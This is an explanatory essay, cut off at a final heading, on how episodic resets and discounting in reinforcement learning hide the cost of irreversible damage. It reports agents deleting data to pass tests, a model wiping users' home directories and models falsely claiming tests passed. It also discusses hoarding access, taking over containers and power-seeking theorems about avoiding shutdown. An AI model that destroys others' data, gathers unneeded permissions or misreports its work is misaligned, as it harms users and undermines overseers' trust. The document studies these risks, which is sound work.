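# Episodic resets in reinforcement learning and the learned cost of irreversible actions

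## Episodes, resets and the claim about irreversible damage

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Most of this training is divided into episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to an end. After each episode, the training system resets the environment to a starting state, whatever the agent did to it. Resets make training easier to repeat and mostly harmless. They may also affect what the agent learns about irreversible damage.

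Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, is asked to fix a bug so that a project's tests pass. The build keeps stopping with an error about a file in an old data folder. The agent deletes the folder, the error goes away, the tests pass, and the training system records a score of 1. The system then deletes the container (the isolated part of a computer where the agent was working) and opens a fresh copy for the next attempt, with the folder restored. The score would still have been 1 if the folder had held somebody's only copy of three years of measurements.

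That case is invented, but OpenAI has reported a similar one. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, the company's report on user feedback about its coding agent, describes a model that sometimes deleted a file and re-created it when an edit failed to apply. The result is correct if the agent finishes, but an interruption between the two steps loses the file.

### The basic terms

At every step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of rewards that follow an action:

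G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of its full weight, and a reward 1,000 steps away has about 0.004%. In an episodic task, the sum of rewards also stops at the last step. Discounting and the end of the episode both limit the credit horizon, which is how far in the future a consequence can occur and still affect an action's return.

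*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of language-model agents as a loop. The current model attempts a task inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where it reads files, runs commands and sees the output. The record of one attempt is called a rollout. The system scores the rollout, for instance by the share of tests that pass, and an algorithm then updates the model's parameters from the rollouts and their scores. In the training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), a rollout ends when the model gives a final answer without calling another tool, when it uses up its allowance of steps or text, or when something crashes.

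One update draws on many rollouts. The experiments in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) used 16 tasks with 8 rollouts each, so 128 isolated environments ran in parallel for every update. Many current methods compare rollouts of the same task and make the choices in the better ones more likely. Suppose three of eight rollouts on the broken build delete the folder and pass, two repair the build properly and pass, and three fail. All five passing rollouts score 1, so the update reinforces both deletion and repair, but it reinforces deletion more because more of the passing rollouts used it.

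### Why designers reset

The plainest reason for resets is that learning takes repetition. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that a standard algorithm needs thousands or millions of trials. Each trial needs a starting state. In their example, a robot practises closing a door, and somebody has to open it again every time. Typical episodic set-ups reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, so the agent runs on its own for a few seconds to a few minutes at a time. Resets are expensive on physical robots. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2021) report in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* that laboratories have used human helpers, scripted motions, mechanical contraptions and even a second robot to put things back. In software, a reset means opening another copy, and a single unit of DeepSeek's platform serves about 3 million sandboxes a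 day.

Resets also vary what the agent sees. A robot that learns to navigate without resets stays in one building, whereas one that is reset can start each episode in a room it has never visited. *When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset* (2023) stresses this advantage. Designers sometimes impose a time limit on tasks with no natural end solely to get this variety.

Resets also get the agent out of dead ends. A robot arm can push an object so far away that no sequence of movements will bring it back, and without outside help, all further practice is wasted. But resets also make it harder for the agent to learn caution, because they remove the long, unproductive period that would have lowered the return from pushing the object away.

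Two further motives apply to language-model agents. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), who work for the sandbox company Daytona, explain in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that one attempt must not contaminate another or distort its reward. The other motive is safety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues for sandboxes because real databases and live websites cannot absorb the mistakes of an agent that is still learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, makes sandboxing a rule without exceptions, because an agent exploring with access to a live delete button can fire an irreversible action "ten thousand times at 3 a.m." Its sequence of stages excludes irreversible actions from training and allows them only in production, where a human must confirm the risky ones.

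The rule is sound, but it means that an agent may take its first truly irreversible action after training ends. Whether an action is irreversible depends partly on its surroundings. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) say that exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write that state back alone, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Developers can meet these requirements when an agent deletes a folder in a training sandbox, since they hold the original image and no outsider saw the change. The same deletion on a laptop without backups can't be exactly reversed, because there is no full record to restore. The command is the same in both cases, so to be safe an agent has to check for a backup or treat every deletion as if there were none.

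### Three boundaries that usually coincide

The end of an episode can refer to three separate events. The environment returns to a starting state. Credit assignment stops, so later consequences no longer change the return of earlier actions. The agent loses its memory, meaning the text in its context and any notes it kept. Its parameters carry over, but they change only through the update and don't store a record of what happened. In a disposable sandbox, all three events happen together, so it is easy to treat them as one.

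An environment can reset without the learning algorithm ignoring the rewards that would have followed. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) does this with bootstrapping. When a time limit cuts an episode off, the algorithm adds an estimate of the future reward the agent would have gone on to collect. If that estimate is lower for damaged states, the algorithm can assign a lower value to actions that cause damage, even when the episode ends before the consequences occur.

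In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the unit that designers choose to call an episode from the stretch of time over which training actually pushes the model to care about consequences. In his example, each day's agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the designers call each day an episode. The environment does not fully reset between episodes, because what one agent does affects the next. Whether credit also crosses the boundary between episodes depends on the algorithm. Carlsmith reports, from experiments by Krueger and colleagues in 2020, that a basic policy-gradient method (one that directly raises the probability of well-rewarded actions) learns to take the 1 point. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, sometimes learned to give almost 90% of the time, even though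 it ignored rewards from later episodes. The likely reason is that an agent that usually gives also usually receives 10 points from the day before, so its average reward for giving looks high.

An agent that remembers earlier attempts can discover that a folder it deleted is still missing. But training does not penalize the deletion for this unless it also assigns credit to actions in earlier attempts. The table gives one example of each combination at the end of an attempt.

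| Environment | Credit | Memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored | Stops | Wiped | A coding agent in a disposable sandbox, scored by tests |
| Restored | Stops | Kept | A coding agent that carries notes between fresh sandboxes, with a separate score in each |
| Restored | Continues | Wiped | A simulated walking robot that meets a time limit, with bootstrapping |
| Restored | Continues | Kept | An agent that tries one maze several times, remembers each try and earns credit for the total |
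| Persists | Stops | Wiped | Carlsmith's daily choice, if each day's agent has no record of the day before |
| Persists | Stops | Kept | An office assistant with a lasting workspace and notes, scored on each day's work alone |
| Persists | Continues | Wiped | A long software project in which the agent loses its context midway and final tests score the whole |
| Persists | Continues | Kept | A household robot that learns on the job, judged on how clean the home stays over its lifetime |

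### Two forms of option preservation

Option preservation means keeping an agent's future choices open, and it covers two quite different habits. Reversibility caution is avoiding actions that cannot be undone. Resource hoarding is gathering and keeping slack and access because they might be useful. Slack is time, money, computing power or anything else beyond what the current step needs. Access is the permissions, credentials and connections that let an agent do more.

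Some robotics researchers have built caution about irreversible actions directly into their systems. *Leave no Trace* (2017) treats a sequence of actions as safe if the agent can undo it. It trains a second policy to return the robot to its starting state, and this policy also steps in before the first one does something the second may not be able to reverse. Google's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested a filter that blocks actions it rates as probably irreversible. The agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 50,000 steps, instead of the usual 200. With a suitable threshold for the filter, even an agent that otherwise moved at random never dropped the pole, whereas standard agents typically lasted fewer than 3,000 steps.

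*Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) gives an example of hoarding. Its test environment is a network of containers, and the agent starts with one. The agent works out how to reach the others and takes over space until it can get no more or has made the system unusable. Software then generates a new system and the process begins again.

Keeping options open and avoiding irreversible damage often require the same behavior. An agent that leaves its credentials intact, for example, keeps its access and avoids a loss it could not repair. But the two habits can conflict. If a disk is nearly full and an agent deletes a colleague's dataset to make room for its own work, the agent gains options while the colleague permanently loses the data. Making a backup does the opposite, using disk space and time so that the data can be restored later. Evidence that an agent tends to keep its options open therefore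 does not show whether it will be careful with other people's data.

### The claim in steps

The worry about resets can now be put as an argument:

1. Irreversible damage does much of its harm after the episode in which the agent causes it.
2. The cost of that later harm does not reach the return, because the reset has removed the damage or because credit has already stopped.
3. Slack and access can raise the return before the episode ends.
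4. Training therefore favours resource hoarding over reversibility caution.

Steps 1 and 2 show only that resets let damage go unpenalized when the current task can succeed without the thing destroyed. If the tests had needed the deleted folder, the rollout would have failed and training would have penalized the deletion. Even when the folder isn't needed, resets only make the agent indifferent to the damage. Training favors the damaging route only if it is quicker or more reliable. Suppose deletion gets the tests to pass nine times in ten and careful repair six times in ten. Their average scores are 0.9 and 0.6, so training favors deletion. Now suppose that outside training, one deletion in ten destroys something worth five successful tasks. Deletion is then worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, less than repair's 0.6, so the policy has learned to prefer the option that is worse in actual use.

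The mathematics of time limits matters for step 2 because it determines which later harms are left out of the return. Records of what survives between rollouts matter too, since a broken file left over from one rollout can lower the score on the next. Designers can also try to make step 2 false. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, the company trained that model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model if it left those edits alone. Harm to the user therefore counted within the episode. Step 3 requires evidence about when gathering spare resources and permissions helps with the task and when it wastes time.

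Step 4 is the hardest to test. The closest thing to an experiment is training robots with rare resets, because researchers can vary the interval between resets and observe what the robot learns. The subgoal-curricula study by Sharma and colleagues compared resets every 200 steps with resets every 200,000. But it used only reversible environments, where the robot could not get permanently stuck, so it can show how much an algorithm depends on resets but provides very little evidence about whether robots learn to avoid irreversible harm.

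An agent may also end up caring about something other than what training rewards. Carlsmith imagines a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. It might learn to want coins within ten minutes or coins for all time, and both goals could earn the same score. Similarly, a language model may learn from human writing to respect other people's files, and later training need not remove that respect if the reward doesn't depend on what happens to the files.

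Destructive actions by deployed agents are also relevant to step 4, though a deletion has many possible causes besides resets. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported a few cases in which the model, running without a sandbox, wiped a user's home directory. OpenAI attributed this to an honest mistake involving a variable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card describes a broader tendency to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. The model did this more often than GPT-5.5, though absolute rates were still low.

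## How the end of an episode cuts the cost of damage

Step 2 of the argument holds that the cost of later harm does not reach the return. The definition of the return shows how much goes missing. If nothing ever ends the episode, the discounted sum of rewards has no last term. If the episode ends at step H, the return from step t stops at the reward for that step:

Gₜ(H) = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γ^(H−t−1) R_H

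Ending the episode at step H removes γ^(H−t) G_H from the return at step t. This term is the return from step H onward, discounted back to step t, and it includes all harm after the episode ends.

The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds a final reward, g(S_H), to the finite return. This reward depends on the state in which the episode stops and has the same weight, γ^(H−t). Designers can set it to zero, to a penalty for any damage in the final state, or to an estimate of the return the agent would have received if the episode had continued, which is bootstrapping. All three choices work with the same reset.

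### What lasting damage costs the learner

Suppose a robot in a simulated warehouse tips over a shelf at step t, and the detour around it then costs c in reward at every later step. Without a reset, the shelf would lie there for L steps. Leaving discounting aside, the damage costs cL in total. The learner sees only c(H−t), because the episode ends at step H and the next one begins with the shelf upright. (If the damage wears off before the episode ends, the learner sees the full cL.)

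Suppose an episode lasts H = 200 steps, and a tipped shelf would stay down for L = 1,000,000 steps without a reset, at a cost of c per step. Tipping it over costs the learner 150c at step 50, 50c at step 150, and nothing at the last step, while the true cost is about 1,000,000c each time. If the accident is equally likely at any step, the learner's average cost is about cH/2. This is a fraction H/(2L) of the true cost, or 0.01% here. Doubling the reset frequency halves that fraction. With a reset every 200,000 steps, the longer of the two intervals in the subgoal-curricula study, the fraction would be 10%.

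That calculation overstates the benefit of rare resets, because most agents also discount future costs. A cost of c per step that continues forever has a discounted total of c/(1−γ), so with γ at 0.99 the total can't exceed 100c, however long the damage lasts. With both a time limit and a discount factor, the total is c(1−γ^(H−t))/(1−γ). The table gives this total, in multiples of c, for a shelf that falls halfway through the episode and would lie there for a million steps without a reset. In the last row, no reset comes in that time.

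| Steps between resets | γ = 1 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 632 | 100 |
| 200,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

In the right-hand column, making resets rarer soon stops raising the cost. If a laboratory gave up resets altogether but kept γ at 0.99, the cost of the fallen shelf would rise from 63c to 100c, still a ten-thousandth of the true figure. This combination is realistic. In *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*, Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) used γ = 0.99 for simulated robots that ran with very few resets.

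Discounting and resetting are nearly the same operation. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that a discounted return equals the expected undiscounted return in an environment that ends with probability 1−γ at every step, whatever the agent does. A discount factor of 0.99 acts like a 1% chance at each step that no later reward will count. The average wait for such an ending is 1/(1−γ) steps, which *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) calls the effective horizon. If real resets also arrive at random, with probability p per step, the two combine into a single discount factor of γ(1−p). With γ at 0.99 and a reset every 200 steps on average, the effective horizon is about 67 steps. The shorter of the two horizons mostly determines the combined one, so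 lengthening the other has little effect.

This analysis assumes that the damage lowers the reward. If the shelf stands in a corner where the robot never drives, c is zero, so the learned cost is zero at every reset frequency and discount factor. Similarly, no test reads the data folder from the earlier example, so longer episodes alone would not raise the learned cost of deleting it.

### Jumping at the last moment

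Because c(H−t) shrinks as the end approaches, irreversible damage reduces the return least just before the reset. Pardo and colleagues built a small problem called Last Moment that isolates this effect. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every step there gives a reward of −1.

In an episode of H steps, jumping at step k gives a total reward of 1 − (H−k). If H is ten, jumping at the first step gives −8, jumping at the ninth gives 0, and jumping at the tenth gives 1. An agent that receives the remaining time as an input can learn to wait for nine steps and then jump. The trap is still permanent, but the reset removes the agent before it receives the first penalty. An agent without this input can't identify the last step, so in any episode longer than two steps its best policy is never to jump.

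Now remove the time limit. Counting from the moment of the jump, the discounted return is

1 − γ − γ² − γ³ − … = 1 − γ/(1−γ) = (1−2γ)/(1−γ)

This is zero at γ = 1/2 and negative above it. At γ = 0.99 it is −98, so the agent should never jump. At γ = 0.4 it is +1/3, so the agent should jump immediately, even though no reset will ever come. A very short-sighted agent treats the trap much like an agent on its last step.

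Queue of Cars, a second problem from the same paper, shows a milder version of this effect. A car sits nine places from its exit. Waiting in the queue moves it forward with probability 50% per step. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 80% but carries a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, so a collision carries no penalty beyond the lost chance of getting there. With unlimited time, waiting always succeeds eventually, while always overtaking succeeds only about 35% of the time (assuming that the remaining 10% leaves the car where it is). With nine steps left, waiting succeeds 0.2% of the time and overtaking 13%. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent with a clock adapted its risk-taking to the time left and its distance from the exit, while agents without one settled on various fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking.

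Shortage of time is what makes the crash worth risking here, an early sign of the value of slack.

### The robot that dives and the robot that keeps hopping

Pardo and colleagues also tested time limits on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for each time step it survives. The episode ends early if the robot's body drops below 0.7 metres. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

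In the first experiment, episodes lasted at most 300 steps. One version of the agent received the remaining time as an extra input. It learned to hop forward efficiently and to dive forward just before the limit to gain a little more distance. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". If the simulation had continued, the robot would have hit the ground. Standard PPO, without the extra input, did not learn the dive. When γ was set to 1, standard PPO's training became unstable, and it sometimes learned to stand still and collect the survival bonus.

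In the second experiment the aim was to hop indefinitely. The agent had no clock, and the algorithm bootstrapped whenever a time limit cut an episode short:

value of a state = rewards until the cut-off + γ^(H−t) × estimated value of the state at the cut-off

The limit during training was 300 steps according to the paper's experimental section, though its introduction has 200. In testing, the robot hopped for the full limit of a million steps, which is about two hours of simulated time and more than 3,000 times as long as any episode it had trained on. Standard PPO did significantly worse, whether trained on episodes of 300 steps or the usual 1,000.

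The same robot was reset every few hundred steps in both cases, but it learned to fall on purpose in one and to avoid falling for as long as it was observed in the other, so the reset alone can't explain the difference. Diving just before the time limit increases the robot's total reward because the algorithm counts all reward after the limit as zero, and because the clock lets the agent time the dive. When the algorithm uses an estimate of future reward instead of zero, a robot about to hit the ground has a much lower value than one in mid-hop, and the extra distance from diving no longer makes up for the difference.

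The same is true in the Last Moment problem, where each step in the trap gives a reward of −1 and leads to another step in the trap, so the trap's value is −1/(1−γ). With bootstrapping, a jump at the last step is worth 1 − γ/(1−γ), the same as if the episode never ended. At γ = 0.99, the learner values that jump at −98 instead of the +1 it would be worth without bootstrapping, even though the environment still resets one step later.

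Patil and colleagues worked out what happens when an agent has no clock and the algorithm treats the future value at a time limit as zero. The zeros shrink a state's learned value, more so when time limits fall there more often. In the trap, with γ at 0.99, the correct value is −100. If one visit in ten coincides with a time limit, the learned value settles at −1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about −9, so the trap looks about one eleventh as bad as it is. When Patil and colleagues removed the bootstrapping from their method, its performance on simulated robot tasks dropped significantly. None of those tasks contained irreversible states, so the result supports bootstrapping as a way to learn, but only the arithmetic above connects bootstrapping to caution.

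### Where bootstrapping fails

An estimate of future reward helps only if it is roughly right, and the algorithm has to learn it from the same short episodes. Those episodes provide the least evidence about damage done near the end, which is the damage bootstrapping is needed to account for. Suppose every jump in the training data of the Last Moment problem happened at the final step. The agent would never have spent a step in the trap, so the trap's estimated value would still be its initial value, perhaps zero, and the jump would again look like a gain of 1.

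An episode can also end before the damage appears. Suppose a robot cracks a water pipe and the flood arrives 1,000 steps later. If every episode starts with a dry building and lasts 200 steps, no episode ever contains a flood. Even if the algorithm bootstraps at the cut-off, it has never seen a state from which to learn that a cracked pipe has a low value. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and recommend varying the starting states. This worked well in their small grid world, where episodes lasted three steps and began in random cells, with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. The bootstrapping agent learned to head for the 50 even from cells where it couldn't arrive in time, because other episodes had started closer to that corner and the values learned there spread outward. For the pipe, this would mean starting some episodes in a building that is already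 flooded.

Training software often stores episodes end to end in one array, which also creates a risk of programming error. The entry after a cut-off is the first state of the next episode. A program that mistakenly used that entry for the continuation value would credit the agent, right after the damage, with the value of a repaired environment. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for assigning credit, has to exclude that entry explicitly.

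The remaining gap is there by design. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software interface for training environments, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. In truncation, time runs out although the task could have continued, and the algorithm should bootstrap. In termination, the agent reaches a state that ends the task itself, such as success or failure, and the value after it is zero by definition. The older interface, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two.

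Their example is a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, the agent receives no penalty for crossing it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later, because the crash never happens. If the finish line truncates the episode instead, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, so it scores slightly lower within the race but drives more safely near the end.

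An agent can also learn caution from termination. A fall ends Hopper's episode, and the robot loses all the reward it would still have collected, so an early fall greatly reduces its return. But when an agent ends the episode by succeeding, the value after the end is zero regardless of what it broke on the way, so the later effects of that damage don't lower its return. This happens when a coding agent submits its answer, just as it does when the car reaches the finish line.

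### One score for the whole rollout

Language-model agents usually train under that second kind of ending. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the agent receives its only reward when the interaction ends, γ is 1, and all values after the end are zero. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) models text generation in the same way, with the end-of-text marker leading to a state that the process never leaves and that gives no reward.

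When γ is 1, the final score counts at full weight for the first step of the rollout. Some programs set γ a little below 1 when they estimate the credit for each token, the piece of text that a model generates at one time. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that they do this to reduce noise and leave the final reward undiscounted. The credit horizon therefore covers the entire rollout, however long, and ends when the rollout does.

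This changes the cost formula. There is no loss of c per step to add up, so the number of steps left no longer sets the cost directly. When tests check the final state of the sandbox, the cost of breaking something is

probability of passing with the thing intact − probability of passing with it broken

Deleting a configuration file that the tests need does less harm early in the episode, because the agent still has time to notice and write the file again. Deleting it on the last turn makes the tests fail. Deleting a file that the tests never use doesn't change the probability of passing, so the cost is zero on every turn.

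Many algorithms then assign credit evenly across a rollout. In the broken-build example, five of eight rollouts passed, so the average score was 0.625 and each passing rollout scored 0.375 above it. The simplest methods that compare rollouts in a group apply that 0.375 to every token in a passing rollout, so the command that deleted the folder is reinforced as strongly as the command that ran the tests. Other methods train a critic, a second model that estimates the value of each step, and can give steps different credit. But the critic that Ren and colleagues use learns to predict the final score, so it can learn that deleting the folder raises the chance of passing. Its training data doesn't show that somebody will want the folder next month, so adding its estimate after the end of the rollout would not account for that loss.

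A rollout that runs out of budget looks more like a truncation, but the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes treatments other than bootstrapping. Cutting rollouts at a fixed budget makes the shorter budget part of the task, and one method that stops rollouts early labels them as failures and assigns them an explicit failure reward. *OPAL* (2026), an environment in which coding agents improve libraries of formal proofs, scores whatever files exist when the budget ends. It also warns the agent after 80% of its turns and asks it to get the project into a state that compiles. The agent therefore knows roughly how much time is left, as the diving Hopper did, and its score depends on one final moment. In training, this arrangement would meet both conditions for a photo finish, though nothing in *OPAL* shows agents turning destructive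 after the warning.

### Damage that the task itself punishes

When an agent breaks something early, the damage lasts for the rest of the episode, and many tasks become impossible after one bad move. One could object that training on thousands of such tasks should teach caution despite the resets.

Agents can learn to take care with irreversible actions that affect things the task needs. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can never pull them, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that loses 0.1 per step, gains 1 for each box on a target and gains 10 for finishing the level. The agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, and most of these circles start within the first five steps. Walking gives the network time to improve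 its plan before it makes an irreversible push. When the researchers gave the network six extra steps of computation before its first move, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. Six steps of walking reduce the reward by 0.6, so counting only the finishing bonus, they increase the expected reward if they raise the chance of solving the level by more than six percentage points.

The credit horizon doesn't have to be long for the agent to learn the cost of a bad push. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar agent, trained with γ = 0.97, that solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen. That discount factor gives an effective horizon of about 33 steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues report a median solution length of 30 steps for the same set of training levels, so the consequences of a bad push arrive soon enough to affect what the agent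 learns.

Language-model agents can fall into the same traps. *TSR* (2026), which describes a method for searching among possible moves during training, gives a Sokoban example in which the agent pushes a box where it can't be freed and then circles aimlessly until the episode ends. The method tries several moves and keeps one that avoids the dead end. The stuck box ruins the score, so both the search and the training discourage the moves that trap it.

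*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) keeps the box but makes it only an obstacle. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The short route pushes the box into a corner for good. A longer route pushes it sideways, to a place from which the agent could move it back. The environment resets after each episode, which lasts at most 100 steps. A score hidden from the agent subtracts 10 for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall. After a million steps of training, two standard algorithms (A2C and Rainbow) collected high rewards regardless of whether the box could be moved back.

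Leike and colleagues expected this, since the reward ignored the box and penalized the longer route more. Longer episodes would not have changed the result. The contrast with Sokoban suggests that agents protect only the boxes they need, but the agents also differed in their networks, algorithms and amount of training. A cleaner experiment would put boxes the agent needs and boxes it doesn't need in the same level, then test whether a single agent protects only the ones it needs. The agent might instead learn a general reluctance to push things into corners, which would be an encouraging sign that learned caution can extend to objects that don't affect the reward.

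When an agent trains on a mixture of tasks, the caution it learns depends on how often damage lowers its score and whether it can tell when that will happen. In the earlier example, deleting the folder passed the tests nine times in ten and careful repair six times in ten. Suppose that in a share q of the training tasks the tests need the folder, so deletion always fails there. An agent that can't tell the tasks apart scores 0.9(1−q) on average by deleting and 0.6 by repairing, so deleting scores higher until q reaches one third. An agent that can tell them apart scores highest by repairing in the tasks that need the folder and deleting in the others. With q at one tenth, that scores 0.87, against 0.81 for always deleting. An agent that is better at telling tasks apart therefore learns to be careful only where damage lowers its score, and it deletes a folder that matters only to its owner.

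Language-model training shows a similar pattern, though with ordinary bad habits rather than destructive acts. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that works in a command line. Its training reward was 1 if all tests passed on the final state of its container and 0 otherwise. For each kind of mistake, they picked 20 moments at which the untrained model had made it and sampled 16 continuations from each. After training on test results alone, the model wrote invalid commands less than 1% of the time. False claims about tests, such as reporting a pass without having run them, fell only from 26.7% to 22.5%. Printing binary files as text, a messy habit that need not affect the result, rose from 4.1% to 21.9%.

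A command that can't run tends to make passing harder. But a false claim doesn't lower the reward when the work happens to be right, so the reward reinforces the claim along with everything else in the rollout. When Tian and colleagues started rollouts at the points where these mistakes arise and gave the reward only if the model also avoided the mistake, false claims fell to 8.1%.

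## Why spare resources and access pay before the reset

A reset erases the agent's gains as well as the damage it has done. Extra disk space disappears with the container, an administrator password stops working, and money left in a test account is deleted with the account. So resets alone don't give an agent a reason to acquire resources or access. If a spare permission and a lost file both mattered only after the episode ended, neither would affect training.

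An agent that gains a permission can use it to earn reward before the episode ends. But when an agent deletes a folder, the loss mostly comes after the reset or falls on someone whose losses the reward doesn't measure.

### A file and a permission

An invented example shows how this works. A coding agent loses one point for every step it takes, so each step it saves is worth a point. Near the start of a 100-step episode it can delete a file that is in its way, which saves 3 steps. There is a 5% chance that the agent will need the file again before the end, at a cost of 20 steps. There is also a 50% chance that the file's owner will need it afterwards, at a cost equal to 200 steps. Separately, the agent can ask for wider permissions than the task requires. Asking takes 1 step, and there is a 20% chance that the permissions will later save 15. The expected gains are:

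deleting, as the learner sees it = 3 − 0.05 × 20 = +2

deleting, with the owner's loss included = 2 − 0.5 × 200 = −98

asking for permissions = 0.2 × 15 − 1 = +2

Both actions earn the agent 2 points, so training favors them equally. To make deletion a net loss for the agent, the designers need to set a penalty of just over 2% of the owner's expected loss of 100 points. Such a small penalty is enough only because deletion gains the agent so little. If deleting the file saved 30 steps instead of 3, the penalty would have to exceed 29% of the owner's expected loss.

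Both sums depend on how many steps are left in the episode. Suppose needs arise at a steady rate, so that each remaining step lowers the expected net gain from deleting by 0.01 points and raises the expected net gain from asking for the permissions by 0.03. With n steps left, the expected net gain is 3 − 0.01n points for deleting and 0.03n − 1 for asking.

| Steps left | Learner's gain from deleting | Learner's gain from asking | Owner's expected loss from deletion |
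|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +2.8 | −0.4 | 100 |
| 100 | +2 | +2 | 100 |
| 400 | −1 | +11 | 100 |

With very frequent resets, the agent learns to delete the file without gathering permissions. With rare resets, it learns to gather permissions and to keep files it may need itself. It learns to both gather permissions and delete the file only when it has between about 34 and 300 steps left. More frequent resets therefore make gathering permissions less worthwhile, contrary to a loose reading of the claim. But if the agent will never need the file again, deleting it earns 3 points at every episode length.

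### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The 20% chance that the permissions would prove useful was an assumption. The best-known formal argument that options tend to be worth having comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe an environment with a finite number of states and leave the reward open. They then work out what an optimal policy would do under each possible reward function, and define the power of a state s as

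POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average over reward functions R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest expected discounted return available from s under the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of one step's reward. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in its current state forever or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

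One of Turner and colleagues' results holds at every discount factor. Suppose the agent can go left or right, and the possible futures on the right include a copy of those on the left. For any reward function that makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes right better. Going right is therefore optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as going left. But the copy must match exactly, state by state, and the agent must have no other route into either set of futures. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have such symmetries.

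Another result requires only a match between the places where the agent can end up in the long run. This looser condition covers many more environments, but the result applies only to agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, the limiting case of γ = 1. Such agents tend to head for parts of the environment with more places to settle, so they tend to avoid shutdown. If an episode always finishes in the same final state, there is only one such place, so every policy has the same long-run average reward and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one action to another. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal policies accumulate resources at other agents' expense when γ is close to 1.

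The theory also predicts some caution about irreversible actions. In one example, a robot is crossing a room that contains a vase. Optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because that would rule out every future in which it is intact. "Tend" here refers to a count over reward functions, many of which give different rewards for a whole vase and a broken one. But a training run uses a single reward function. If that function ignores the vase, as the reward in *AI Safety Gridworlds* ignored the box, an optimal policy can break it to save one step.

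The discount factor also affects how much irreversibility matters. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their power differs by at most 1−γ times the range of possible rewards. A mistake that the agent can undo in one step therefore changes its power by at most 1% of that range at γ = 0.99 and at most 50% at γ = 0.5. Only a far-sighted agent has good reason to treat reversible mistakes as minor and worry about irreversible ones.

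A theorem about optimal policies may not describe what training finds, because an optimal policy accounts for every useful option, while a learning algorithm can reinforce only what the agent tries. If an agent asks for wider permissions in one rollout in 1,000, and they help one time in five, the benefit appears in one rollout in 5,000, and random variation between the other rollouts can easily hide it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) narrows the gap between theorem and training by showing that power-seeking tendencies extend to decision-making procedures that are far from optimal, provided they are retargetable, which roughly means that a change of reward can redirect them to a different outcome.

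*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) identifies another limit. In many situations, an agent's options can't be usefully ranked by power, so the general tendency to pursue power doesn't help predict which one it will choose. It is hard to say, for instance, whether 100 gigabytes of disk or a second login gives a coding agent more power. According to the paper, predictions should be better where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which a disposable container does not offer.

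### Goals that fit the training record

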